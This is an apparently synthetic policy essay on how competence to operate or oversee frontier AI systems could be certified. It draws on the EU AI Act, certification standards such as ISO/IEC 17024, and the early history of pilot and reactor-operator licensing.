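# Certifying who is competent to operate or oversee frontier AI before there are recognised experts

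## Why AI operators are hard to certify, and what the law already asks of them

To certify the people who run advanced AI systems, some body would have to test them and state publicly that they can do the job, as already happens in some form for crane drivers, radiologists and airline pilots. Examiners in those trades rely on practitioners with years in the job, records of past cases, and methods that most practitioners agree on. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has very little of that so far. A European Union law will nevertheless require organisations, from December 2027, to assign competent people to oversee certain AI systems. Nobody has yet settled what "competent" means in that law, or how an organisation would prove that its overseers are competent.

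A project at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a fair idea of what operating AI agents involves. In early August 2026, a small team there set Claude agents to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. (An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a file editor.) Andrew Wiles had published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalising it meant rewriting it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents finished in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code. People did little of the mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the run, sent occasional remarks about priorities, such as a request to get Mazur's theorem done soon. According to Anthropic's technical account of the run, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement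 of the theorem.

The first evidence that Peng is good at this is that Lean accepted the proof and a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. But Peng's steering was only one of several things that produced this result. A number of early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together. Things improved when the team moved the agents onto Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed. It keeps a graph of the statements to prove, so any agent can see what is ready to work on. Designing the platform may therefore have mattered more than steering the agents during the run, or the model may simply have been good enough.

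Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a second run, completed by November, in which 1,000 agents with a newer model reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. The two runs are not directly comparable, because the agents in the second started from a list of 60 statements and could build on 47 intermediate results from the first. Even so, an examination written in September to test how well a person steers such a project would have tested a skill that the same company could do without two months later.

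Formalisation is also unusually easy to examine, because Lean checks the finished product. There is no equivalent check for a person who directs agents to rewrite a hospital's billing software. A correct proof is also no evidence of whether the operator can notice when agents do something they should not and stop them. In the November run, software largely did this job. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and an offline monitor reviewed the team's actions.

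### Operators, overseers and the kinds of approval

Peng was an operator, that is, a person who directs an AI system at work, sets its tasks and can stop it. An overseer has a different assignment: to watch a system's behaviour or output, and to correct, override or stop it when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate the two roles with an example from radiology. A hospital uses an AI tool that examines head CT scans for bleeding and gives each scan a probability. The radiologists and emergency doctors who look at its flags and decide on treatment are working with the tool, and come closest to being its operators. The senior radiologist who audits their decisions is an overseer, and so is the clinical safety officer who watches whether the tool's accuracy drifts over time. In a small clinic one person might do both jobs. The hospital itself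 is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use under its own authority. (The EU's AI Act uses "operator" in another sense, for companies in the supply chain. Manufacturers, importers and deployers are all operators under the Act.)

The same hospital illustrates four kinds of approval. Its radiologists need a medical licence, which is legal permission to practise. Many also hold a certificate, in which a body, here a specialty board, states that a person has met its standard. In the United States a licensed doctor may practise without a certificate, although hospitals often require one. Neither the licence nor the certificate entitles a radiologist to thread a catheter into a brain artery at that hospital. The hospital decides which procedures each clinician may perform there, which is called privileging, and another hospital may decide differently about the same person. In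 accreditation, an outside body approves an institution, such as the programme that trained the radiologist or the board that certified her, without examining the radiologist herself.

Some of these kinds of approval can change much faster than others. A new licensing requirement usually takes legislation, but a hospital can withdraw a privilege within days if a technique turns out badly. This difference matters more for AI than for radiology because an AI operator's job may change within two months.

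### How a certification normally comes about

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. It leaves each certifying body to determine what a welder or a crane driver must know, but sets rules for how it does so and how it runs its examinations. Accreditation bodies use the standard to decide which certifying bodies to approve. The 2012 edition defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, so knowing the right answers is not enough.

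Designing a certification exam starts with a job analysis, a systematic study of what the job requires. For crane drivers, the certifying body gathers experienced drivers and has them list their tasks, such as reading a load chart, inspecting the wire rope, and judging when the wind makes a lift unsafe. A larger sample of drivers then rates each task by how often it comes up and how bad a mistake would be. The certifying body uses these ratings to plan the exam. If load charts carry a fifth of the total weight, about a fifth of the questions deal with them.

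Experienced people also write the questions and agree on the right answers. The certification body tries the questions out and discards any that strong candidates get wrong as often as weak ones. Practical tests need examiners, and ISO/IEC 17024 requires examiners to be competent in the field they examine.

Then the body needs a cut score, the mark that separates a pass from a fail. One widely used procedure comes from William Angoff, an American specialist in testing, who described it in 1971. Each judge pictures a candidate who is only just competent. For every question, the judge estimates the probability that this borderline candidate would answer correctly. One judge's estimates, added up, give the score which that judge expects of the borderline candidate. The average of these totals over all the judges is the cut score. In symbols, where $p_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s estimate for question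 $i$ and there are $J$ judges:

$$\text{cut score} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} p_{ij}$$

Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions for crane drivers.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
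| Total | 3.40 | 2.95 | 3.55 | 3.30 |

The cut score is 3.30 out of 5, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. The judges differ somewhat, but leaving out any one of A, B or C keeps the cut score between about 3.2 and 3.5, so the pass mark is still four correct answers.

The body then has to find out whether the examination works. Reliability is how closely the results from two examiners, or two sittings of the test, agree. It is fairly easy to check by having two examiners mark the same candidate independently. Validity is how well the result predicts performance in the job, so checking it requires records from the job. For crane drivers, the body would compare examination scores with accidents, near misses and supervisors' ratings. ISO/IEC 17024 requires certifying bodies to keep confirming that their examinations are fair, valid and reliable, and to have a procedure for recertifying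 people when their certificates expire.

### Where the procedure breaks down

The first difficulty in certifying people who oversee AI is the job analysis, which must draw on people who have done the job long enough to do it well. Workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, give an idea of what happens without that experience. Four groups of three people, with backgrounds in psychology or computer science, oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or roughly 15 seconds each. Although they knew the subject matter, they often re-marked every answer, which they later called ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted a clearer idea of their role.

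An analyst who based the examination on what these people did would have included a bad method. The workshops were small, and Faas and colleagues ran them to design better screens for overseers, so they are weak evidence of how overseers behave in general. But the participants were experts in the task that the AI had taken over, and employers choosing overseers today often can't find anyone better qualified.

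There is also probably no single job to analyse. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight (correcting one report for one patient), systemic oversight (watching for drift over many cases and having the model retrained) and compliance oversight (enforcing regulations and contracts). These call for different people. Effective oversight also has several meanings. In the least demanding sense, a person takes over when the system fails. In a stricter sense, the person spots the system's errors. In the strictest, the person intervenes on bad output and trusts good output well enough that the person and system together outperform either alone. Someone could be excellent at taking over but poor at spotting errors, so an examiner would have to decide which to test. Gaube and colleagues think that current systems are so complex and opaque, and released so soon after development, that it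 is difficult even to identify the capabilities operators and overseers need.

Exam writers would find few agreed answers to questions such as how to organise ten agents that have settled on a wrong idea. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, call the management of agents "more art than science" and say that it relies on intuition and trial and error. They also show that it affects results. On 23 hard mathematics problems, agents running the same model solved 35% when they worked independently, 57% as a team of four, and 78% when organised in phases that explored alternative ideas and had a team check each promising answer. Findings like this could go into an examination. Exam writers could also draw on the much older study of how to manage people, from which the researchers took several of their ideas.

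I would not lean on the result too hard as examination material, though.

Lattimer and colleagues tested one model on these problems and compared ways of organising agents, not the people who organise them. Their figures therefore don't show whether some operators are reliably better than others, which a certificate would have to establish. Anthropic has run similar trials, in which swarms of agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together while the researchers varied the model, the number of agents and the instructions. Such trials may in time supply some of the records of past cases that the field lacks.

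The failure is easy to overlook in the cut score because the calculation still produces a number. Suppose three judges rate five questions for overseers of AI agents. None of them has met a borderline overseer, since nobody has yet sorted overseers into good and bad. Judge A imagines a capable software engineer, and her estimates add up to 4.2. Judge B imagines an office worker with a day's training, and his total is 1.8. Judge C's total is 2.7. The cut score is the average, 2.9, so candidates need three correct answers to pass. Without Judge B it would be 3.45, and they would need four. The standard error of the cut score (the standard deviation of the judges' totals divided by the square root of the number of judges) is 0.70 marks for this panel, compared with 0.18 for the crane panel.

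Close agreement among judges would not show that they were right either, because three judges who had all learned from the same developer's documentation might agree to within a tenth of a mark and all be wrong. Panels often guard against this by looking at how real candidates did on each question, but that helps only if someone knows which of those candidates were competent.

The comparison with job performance has the same gap, and there is too little time to make it. A certifying body has to follow people long enough for failures to show up, and by then those people may be working with a different model, or the task may have disappeared, as Peng's steering did.

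Despite these difficulties, a new certification body could still follow much of ISO/IEC 17024. It could keep its examiners free of conflicts of interest, protect its exam questions, treat candidates alike, hear appeals and withdraw certificates. Even if it did all of this well, it could still certify people who are not competent.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their use. Annex III lists systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, mark students' work or help to run the electricity supply. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, counts as high-risk under Annex I. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of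 the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended wording.

Article 14(4) concerns what the provider, the company that develops the system, hands over to the deployer. The provider has to supply a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
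- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This could serve as a syllabus outline. However, it is a requirement on the product, and the article contains no test to show whether an individual overseer falls short of it.

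Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Omnibus did not change this wording, which is the same on the European Commission's *Article 26* page from before the amendment. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and neither paragraph specifies how much competence is necessary.

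The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it considers it disproportionate. Requiring a second person partly makes up for the lack of proof that the first is competent, but less so if both tend to trust the system in the same cases.

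The list in Article 26(2) also shows that a personal certificate could establish little on its own. Faas and colleagues use four conditions for an effective overseer, taken from earlier research by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (not being exhausted or drunk, for example) and the right intentions. An examination can test the knowledge. The employer provides the power to intervene, as well as the "authority" and "support" in Article 26(2), and a candidate who passes the examination may still be exhausted at work months later.

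Article 4 covers many more people, namely staff and others who deal with AI systems on behalf of a provider or deployer, whether or not the system is high-risk. It concerns "AI literacy", roughly the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. The original text obliged organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The amended text, already quoted on the *AI literacy* page of Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), is weaker as a standard for individuals. Organisations must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation of means, which requires an organisation to make the effort but not to achieve the result.

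Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, but the Omnibus also delayed Articles 14 and 26. Their start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

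The Commission's guidance on AI literacy, a related duty, suggests that deployers may not need formal proof that their overseers are competent. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*, the Commission's questions and answers from May 2025, before the Omnibus, required no training certificate and treated internal records as enough. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* also warn that high-risk systems may call for additional measures, and that merely asking staff to read the instructions may be "ineffective and insufficient". The amended Article 4 requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance, and the European AI Board, which advises the Commission and the member states, to adopt recommendations that take account of European competence frameworks. Those recommendations might one day include something like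 a syllabus, but it would cover AI literacy, which falls short of the competence an overseer needs.

A deployer cannot tell from any of this what an overseer under Article 26(2) must demonstrate, or to whom. In March 2026 Gaube and colleagues still listed "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the questions that need an answer, and wrote that the compliance criteria are hard to make testable.

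Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues more harshly that Article 14 requires a capability, while a regulator can observe only procedure, namely that the deployer assigned someone and that the person received training. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point about procedure follows from the wording of the Act. The claim that a regulator cannot verify the capability is less secure, because it would be false if someone built a practical test. In a seeded-fault test, for instance, an examiner plants known errors in a system's output and sees whether the overseer catches them.

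The oversight rules also fail to cover much of the work done with frontier AI, because they depend mainly on a system's purpose, not its capability. The high-risk list includes neither proving theorems nor directing a thousand agents to write software. If Peng's project had run in Europe, Article 26 would not have required anyone to show that he was competent. At most, Article 4 would have required his employer to support his AI literacy.

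In early December 2026, three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before members of the US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None was law. According to "The strongest AI bills yet", published that month by the news outlet Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All of these measures apply to models and the companies that make them, and none would test or license individuals.

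### Five answers and three questions

A government has five main options. It can require individuals to pass an examination from the start, like the flying tests that private aero clubs set for the first pilots. It can have people train from an analysis of the machine, as the first reactor operators did when hardly anyone had run a reactor. It can leave the matter to the workplace, as hospitals do when they let a named clinician perform the first cases of a new technique under supervision. It can license the organisation and let that organisation choose its people. Or it can avoid relying on the operator's competence, either by requiring systems that stay safe when operated badly or by waiting until there is more experience. The choice depends on whether anyone can measure competence before there are recognised experts, whether training makes better overseers and still works after the model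 changes, and who is fit to examine the first candidates. A government that is pessimistic about all three has little reason to examine individuals, and will probably license organisations or try to make the operator's skill matter less.

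## Examining the individual, as with the first pilots

The most direct of the five answers is to let nobody operate or oversee a powerful AI system without first passing a test. One objection is that nobody yet knows enough to write one. Supporters of early examination have a good reply, at least if the test is practical. A written paper requires somebody who knows the right answers, but a practical test only requires a result that onlookers can recognise, even if they can't achieve it themselves or explain how others do.

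The best example is from flying, where Britain's Royal Aero Club in 1910 required candidates to land an aeroplane within 150 yards of a spot they had picked in advance. An official who knew no theory of flying could measure the distance. Because the pass mark was a distance, nobody had to imagine a borderline candidate the way Angoff's judges do. Candidates could also use any technique that worked, which helps when practitioners still disagree about the best one.

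### The first certificates

On 1 January 1910 the Aéro-Club de France gave its first sixteen aeroplane certificates to established fliers without examining them. The list was alphabetical, so Louis Blériot received no. 1 and Wilbur Wright no. 16, according to IRSEM's *1er janvier 1910 brevet pilote* (2025). Later candidates had to take off, land and handle the aeroplane in front of examiners. The Aero Club of America did much the same in 1911. According to Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines*, its first five licences went to established aviators, again in alphabetical order, and everyone after them had to pass a flight test.

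Grandfathering means giving the first practitioners a qualification without the test that later ones must pass. In France this had some basis, because many people had seen the first certificate holders fly. The club had been running competitions for years, and its officials had certified individual performances, such as Henri Farman's flight round a closed one-kilometre course in January 1908.

Grace's Guide's *1910 Aviators Certificates* reports that Britain's first four certificates went to established pilots before the Royal Aero Club had agreed on any test. The dates don't quite fit, since the club's rules took effect on 1 March 1910 and the first two certificates are dated 8 March. The committee may have been using its power to waive the rules. From the fifth certificate on, candidates took the test.

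The rules required a candidate to make three separate flights, on different days if necessary, each of three miles round a circular course without touching the ground. At the end of each flight, he had to stop the engine in the air and glide down to the chosen spot. Officials appointed by the club vouched for every flight. The committee could first ask a candidate to show that he could fly 500 yards and glide down with the engine stopped, which presumably kept the most dangerous beginners off the course.

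The club's procedure was poor by the standards of ISO/IEC 17024. The committee could refuse or withdraw a certificate without giving reasons, its decisions were final, and it could waive any rule in "special cases". It also declined all responsibility for accidents during the tests. Even so, the test measured something real. A modern certifying body could have fair procedures and still set an examination that measured very little.

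The law did not require the certificate, so it was not a licence either, but the club gave people other reasons to want it. In September 1910 it announced that anyone who flew in a public exhibition without a certificate might have to wait longer to get one. The RAF Museum's *Royal Aero Club Aviator's Certificate* describes the certificate as the way into the club's contests and displays.

The museum also describes a later, harder version of the test. Pilots had to fly two distances of at least five kilometres in figures of eight around two posts, climb to at least 50 metres, and stop within 50 metres of the chosen point, down from the original 150 yards (about 137 metres). Candidates in the United States faced similar requirements from 1911. The clubs had started with what a competent flier could manage and asked for more as flying improved.

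### From clubs to governments

The Paris convention of 1919, the first general treaty on air navigation, made governments responsible for certifying pilots. Pilots needed a certificate of competency and a licence that the aircraft's home state had issued or recognised, and an annex set minimum conditions. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and had no federal pilot licences until Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926.

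The Act put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had been an army flying instructor during the war, ran its new Aeronautics Branch, a forerunner of today's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*, he hired Ralph Lockwood as the first inspector on 6 December 1926. Lockwood tested an aircraft the next day, more than three weeks before there were any federal safety regulations, and helped write them.

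By 1926 the United States had plenty of experienced pilots who could help the government decide what to examine. Lockwood had flown in the First World War and then worked as an army test pilot. The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* says the regulations came out of "many conferences" with pilots, operators, manufacturers, the Army, the Navy and the Post Office. The clubs of 1910 are therefore the better precedent for AI. They issued certificates that few people strictly needed, and compulsory federal licensing came about sixteen years later, once there was expertise to draw on.

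The government still couldn't examine everyone at once. MacCracken issued the regulations on 31 December 1926. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, pilots, mechanics and aircraft owners had until 1 March 1927, later extended to 1 May, to apply. Those who applied in time could continue as before until 1 July while the branch processed their applications. It hired 15 inspectors in the fiscal year that ended on 30 June 1927 and hoped to have 50 a year later. The inspectors had to judge applicants' "actual flying ability" as well as their knowledge, and they also inspected aircraft, investigated accidents and enforced the traffic rules.

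MacCracken offered the first licence to Orville Wright, who declined because he no longer flew. Charles Lindbergh thought MacCracken should have it. Licence no. 1 went to MacCracken, no. 2 to his deputy and no. 3 to Lockwood.

The department could require a licence only for flights between states or abroad. *Cheap Flying Schools*, a newspaper item from the period, reports that some schools graduated students with about ten hours of solo flying, and that these pilots could not get a federal licence but could carry passengers within many states. Enforcement was also light. According to an FAA history of its legal office, 54% of those who broke the rules in fiscal year 1928 received no penalty. One investigator went to Boston to interview the head of a flying school, who told him that meteorology was the science of instruments, "because aircraft instruments use a meter". The man was a former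 mechanic with no pilot's licence.

### Did licensed pilots crash less?

If licensing worked, licensed pilots should have had fewer accidents for the same amount of flying. The available figures can't settle whether they did.

The national trend is little help in judging whether licensing made flying safer. A Metropolitan Life Insurance Company survey, summarised in the newspaper article *Safer Than Motoring*, put the American death rate from aeroplane accidents in 1929 at twice that of 1927, the year federal licensing began. But many more people were learning to fly. TIME's *Aeronautics How to Fly* describes a rush of applicants to flying schools in the days after Lindbergh reached Paris in May 1927. One would expect so many beginners to bring a rise in deaths, with or without licences.

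The *Aircraft Year Book*, a trade annual now in the online archive of the Aerospace Industries Association, records 1,062 aeroplane accidents in 1928. Licensed pilots had 556, unlicensed pilots had 349, and pilots with a "letter of authority", apparently a temporary permission, had the other 157. Licensed pilots therefore had 61% of the accidents in the first two groups. They had fewer accidents per mile than unlicensed pilots only if they flew more than 61% of the two groups' combined miles, and the annual does not give separate mileage for each group.

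Even with that figure, it would be hard to separate the effect of the licence from that of the aircraft and the route. Scheduled transport lines had 85 accidents in about 10.5 million miles, or one every 123,000 miles. All other civilian flying had 977 accidents in roughly 20.5 million miles (partly an estimate), or one every 21,000. The transport lines had better aircraft and flew regular routes, many of them marked with lights. The gap was smaller in the second half of 1929, when official figures reported by TIME implied that a person flying 10,000 miles a year could expect an accident after 20 years on scheduled flights and 7.4 years on others.

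The regulations also licensed aircraft. General Aviation News (2011) notes that owners had to give a licensed aircraft a detailed inspection after every 100 hours. Many unlicensed pilots who crashed were flying unlicensed aircraft, so the condition of the aircraft may have contributed more to those crashes than the pilot's lack of a licence.

Accident rates differed widely between groups of pilots even before federal licences existed. In 1922 established companies operated half of the country's 1,200 civilian aeroplanes and had 12 accidents. Itinerant pilots, many of them young and flying neglected army-surplus machines, had 122, according to TIME's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies*. If a licensing law had passed that year and only the companies' pilots had applied, licensed pilots would have looked about ten times safer, even though the examination had not caused the difference.

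Later data have a similar problem. Veregge (1967), in *Type airman certification as related to accidents*, analysed American accidents from 1964. Among qualified pilots, those with higher certificates had fewer accidents, as they should if the examinations work. But student pilots generally had the best record of all, probably because they fly under supervision and in good weather rather than because they are more skilled.

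Individual accident reports might have shown which crashes a better examination could have prevented, but for a time the Aeronautics Branch kept them from the public. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) describes how the Branch first released detailed findings, then switched to half-yearly statistics when the aviation industry objected. It changed this policy only under pressure from senators and the press, after the football coach Knute Rockne died in an airliner crash in 1931.

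This evidence doesn't show whether the licence saved many lives or hardly any. The *Aircraft Year Book* does criticise the examination on one point, warning that a badly trained pilot might pass and still lack the judgement to cope with an emergency that a skilled pilot would handle easily. It blamed pilots for 49% of the accidents in 1928, attributing 29% to poor technique and the rest to causes including bad judgement, disobedience and recklessness. A short flight in front of an inspector is a reasonable test of technique but can miss recklessness, since a reckless pilot can fly carefully for half an hour.

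### Proposals to qualify people who use AI

An "AI driver's licence" would apply individual licensing to AI almost unchanged. In a version from about 2024, people would need a licence to use an advanced AI system, roughly one that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and deployers would have to check that their users held one. An international body such as ISO would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit them. A single class of licence would cover every kind of system. The course and examination together would take five to twelve hours, probably online, and the licence would be permanent unless the speed of change made an expiry date advisable.

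Although it is named after the driving licence, this licence requires no practical test. Candidates would study ethics and safety and then sit an examination, so the scheme would need agreed answers, which the aero clubs did not. Having several independent issuers is also a weakness, because most customers will choose the cheapest and easiest, and an issuer that fails many candidates will lose business. A single class of licence keeps the scheme simple, but it would give the same permission to someone who screens job applications and someone who helps to run a power grid.

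The proposal is aimed largely at deliberate misuse rather than incompetence, and a fraudster can pass an ethics examination. However, a licence in the holder's name might make misuse easier to trace, whether or not the examination measures anything.

A 2023 TIME essay used the American military as its model. The armed forces give dangerous equipment to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30. To control the risk, they require individuals to complete courses, apprenticeships and oral examinations before steering a ship or firing a weapon. Units must also qualify, so an aircraft carrier and its pilots have to show together that they can operate. Authority is separate from skill, so an officer qualified to release weapons must still ask the captain before launching certain types. Qualified people also work from checklists because they get tired and bored.

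The essay proposes similar arrangements for AI. Users would qualify for particular systems, organisations would qualify for the most critical ones, and some decisions would need a person with specific authorisation. Users doing especially dangerous work, such as designing biological agents, might have a personal identification number. The essay concedes that these rules could shut people out, create bureaucracy, vary between jurisdictions and fail to stop determined criminals.

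The military system suits AI better than the driver's licence does because it doesn't rely entirely on examining one person. In Anthropic's second formalisation run, for instance, software checked every command before it ran, so it would make more sense to qualify the whole arrangement than any one operator. But the military can hold oral examinations and apprenticeships because it has experienced people to run them. A civilian agency that copied the system in 2026 would have the forms but very few examiners.

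The essay's first practical step avoids this difficulty. Governments and professional societies would start by collecting and analysing incidents of AI harm, then try out qualifications in several places and compare the results. The secrecy of the early Aeronautics Branch's findings is a warning, because a database of incidents is much less useful for writing examinations if companies can keep the details out of it.

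Anyone can take a voluntary certificate. The best known is probably the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Its multiple-choice examination covers the foundations of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how an organisation should govern AI development and use. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, added a certificate in AI auditing in 2025 and offers it only to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification, which lets it rely on the expertise of an older profession.

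Both certificates are aimed at people who write policies, assess risks or check compliance. A written examination suits that work because questions about laws and standards have right answers. Neither certificate requires candidates to run a system and notice when it goes wrong, so an employer who treated the AIGP as proof of the competence required by Article 26(2) would be relying on the wrong evidence.

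### Would a flying test work for AI?

In a true equivalent of the 1910 test, officials would watch the candidate do a job with a working AI system. Whether they could tell a good operator from a bad one depends on several things that the aero clubs could take for granted.

The clubs needed only three flights because someone who could not fly had almost no chance of completing even one. AI agents, however, often succeed without help. Suppose, for illustration, that agents finish a certain task 60% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a good operator. If the examiner sets ten such tasks and passes anyone whose agents finish at least eight, an operator who adds nothing would pass about 17% of the time, while a good one would fail about 32% of the time. More tasks would reduce both errors, but would make the examination very long if each took a day or more. The examiner would also have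 to rerun the tasks without an operator whenever the model changed, because the 60% would change.

Rare events cause a related problem in examining overseers. If a system makes a serious mistake once in a thousand outputs, an overseer who checks one output a minute would meet one about every two working days. An examiner with only an hour would therefore need a seeded-fault test, in which mistakes are planted for the candidate to find. But the candidate would then know that there are mistakes to find and look harder than she would in her normal work. The club's candidates had no comparable way to look better than they were, because trying harder would not enable someone without the skill to land an aeroplane.

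The 1910 test also resembled the job, because pilots then spent much of their time taking off, circling an airfield in front of a crowd and landing. But it did not cover structural failure or navigation over the sea. Charles Rolls, who held certificate no. 2, died in July 1910 when the tail of his aeroplane broke during a flying display, and Cecil Grace, who held no. 4, disappeared over the English Channel that December. Both men had received their certificates without taking the test. As aviation spread to new uses, governments and armies added new qualifications. The French War Ministry created a separate military certificate in 1911, and the American rules of 1926 distinguished private pilots from two classes of commercial pilot. Ratings for particular types of aircraft came later.

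AI oversight is already at that later stage, with many jobs and no general one to start from. An examiner could use old head scans whose diagnoses are now certain to build a realistic test for a radiologist who checks an AI tool's flags. Passing it would be little evidence that the same person could supervise software agents. A general licence would have to test something all these jobs share, and it isn't clear that they share much beyond basic knowledge.

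The hardest condition to meet is that failure must be visible. When a pilot failed by landing 300 yards from the spot, everyone on the field could see it. A crash was even more obvious, though people could argue about its cause. The RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1909* records that Eugène Lefebvre crashed at Juvisy that September and became the first pilot of a powered aeroplane to die while flying.

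By contrast, a bank employee who oversees an AI system that assesses loan applications might accept its recommendation to reject an applicant who would have repaid. The applicant would go elsewhere, the bank would never learn that the system was wrong, and the employee's record would look the same as if she had been right. An examiner watching her wouldn't see the mistake either, unless he already knew which recommendations were wrong. To know that, he would again need experts or records of how past cases turned out.

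Some AI work, such as formalised proofs, meets this condition, though it would still be hard to tell how much credit the operator deserved. Taking over and stopping a system are better skills to examine. An examiner can make a test system do something plainly forbidden, such as deleting files outside its assigned folder, and time how long the overseer takes to halt it and leave everything in a safe state. The test takes minutes and resembles part of the job, and any observer with a record of the system's actions can see the result. It also corresponds to one of the abilities listed in Article 14(4).

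A regulator could require that test now, just as the clubs required a landing with the engine stopped. It would catch, before an emergency, overseers who don't know how to stop their own system or lack the permissions to do so. Detecting a subtle error in time to stop it is a different skill, and to test it the examiner would still need to know the correct answers.

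## Training people from an analysis of the machine, as with the first reactor operators

An overseer who knows how to stop an AI system may still fail to notice when it needs stopping. Reactor operators face the same difficulty, since most will never see a serious accident and the few who do must recognise it from their instruments. A regulator can't wait for enough accidents to learn which operators cope well, but it can ask engineers how the reactor might fail, work out what an operator would see and should do in each case, and have people practise beforehand.

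This way of training still needs experts, but they can be the machine's designers, who know a good deal about how it can break even if nobody has operated it yet. The case for it also gets stronger as the machine gets more reliable, because operators get less practice. In the late 1960s, nearly all American reactor operators could take part in startups, shutdowns or sudden changes of power within any two-year period. Newer, larger plants would run much longer without stopping, giving their operators fewer such chances, and from 1973 operators needed retraining or a new examination to renew their licences. Someone overseeing an AI agent that works correctly for months similarly gets less practice.

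### Congress insists on a licence

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, did not want to license operators. In May 1954, while Congress was drafting the Atomic Energy Act that would open nuclear power to private companies, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss argued that plant owners should train and monitor their own operators. Senator John Bricker replied that "pulling the wrong lever" could matter to the public as well as to the company, according to the *Operator Licensing History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. Congress sided with Bricker, and the Act required operators to have licences.

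Strauss tried again at a meeting in April 1955. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, he suggested asking Congress to remove the requirement, since the industry's advisers all agreed with him. Harold Price, who ran the regulatory staff, talked him out of it. Price said the rule would be simple and would at first affect only four people in the country, the operators of a research reactor at North Carolina State College.

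The 1955 rule required an operating test and a medical examination. Price had taken the idea from pilot licensing, in which the government examined "competence" and "health" and left management to decide whether a man was reliable. He expected companies that had invested so much in a plant to choose operators carefully. That assumption looked less safe in 1987, when the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant because operators were sleeping on duty.

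### What the first operators could learn from

Private nuclear power was new in 1955, but the government had been running reactors since the war. The 1955 rule waived its tests for people who could prove they had qualified in the Navy or with a government contractor. Idaho National Laboratory says that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, sent the first crew of the submarine Nautilus to train on a prototype in Idaho. According to the American Nuclear Society's *First Criticality at Shippingport*, his group also directed the design of the Shippingport reactor in Pennsylvania, which the local utility Duquesne Light operated. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Friday Nuclear Matinee* (2013) describes the small Vallecitos plant in California, which started up in 1957, before the full-scale Dresden plant in Illinois, and served mainly for training and tests.

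By the mid-1960s, the government's reactors had an experienced workforce. Wilgus and McCool (1965) found in *The Education, Experience, Training, and Certification of Reactor Operators at AEC-Owned Reactors* that certified operators had run reactors for an average of 3.1 to 5.6 years, and certified supervisors for 3.6 to 7.0 years.

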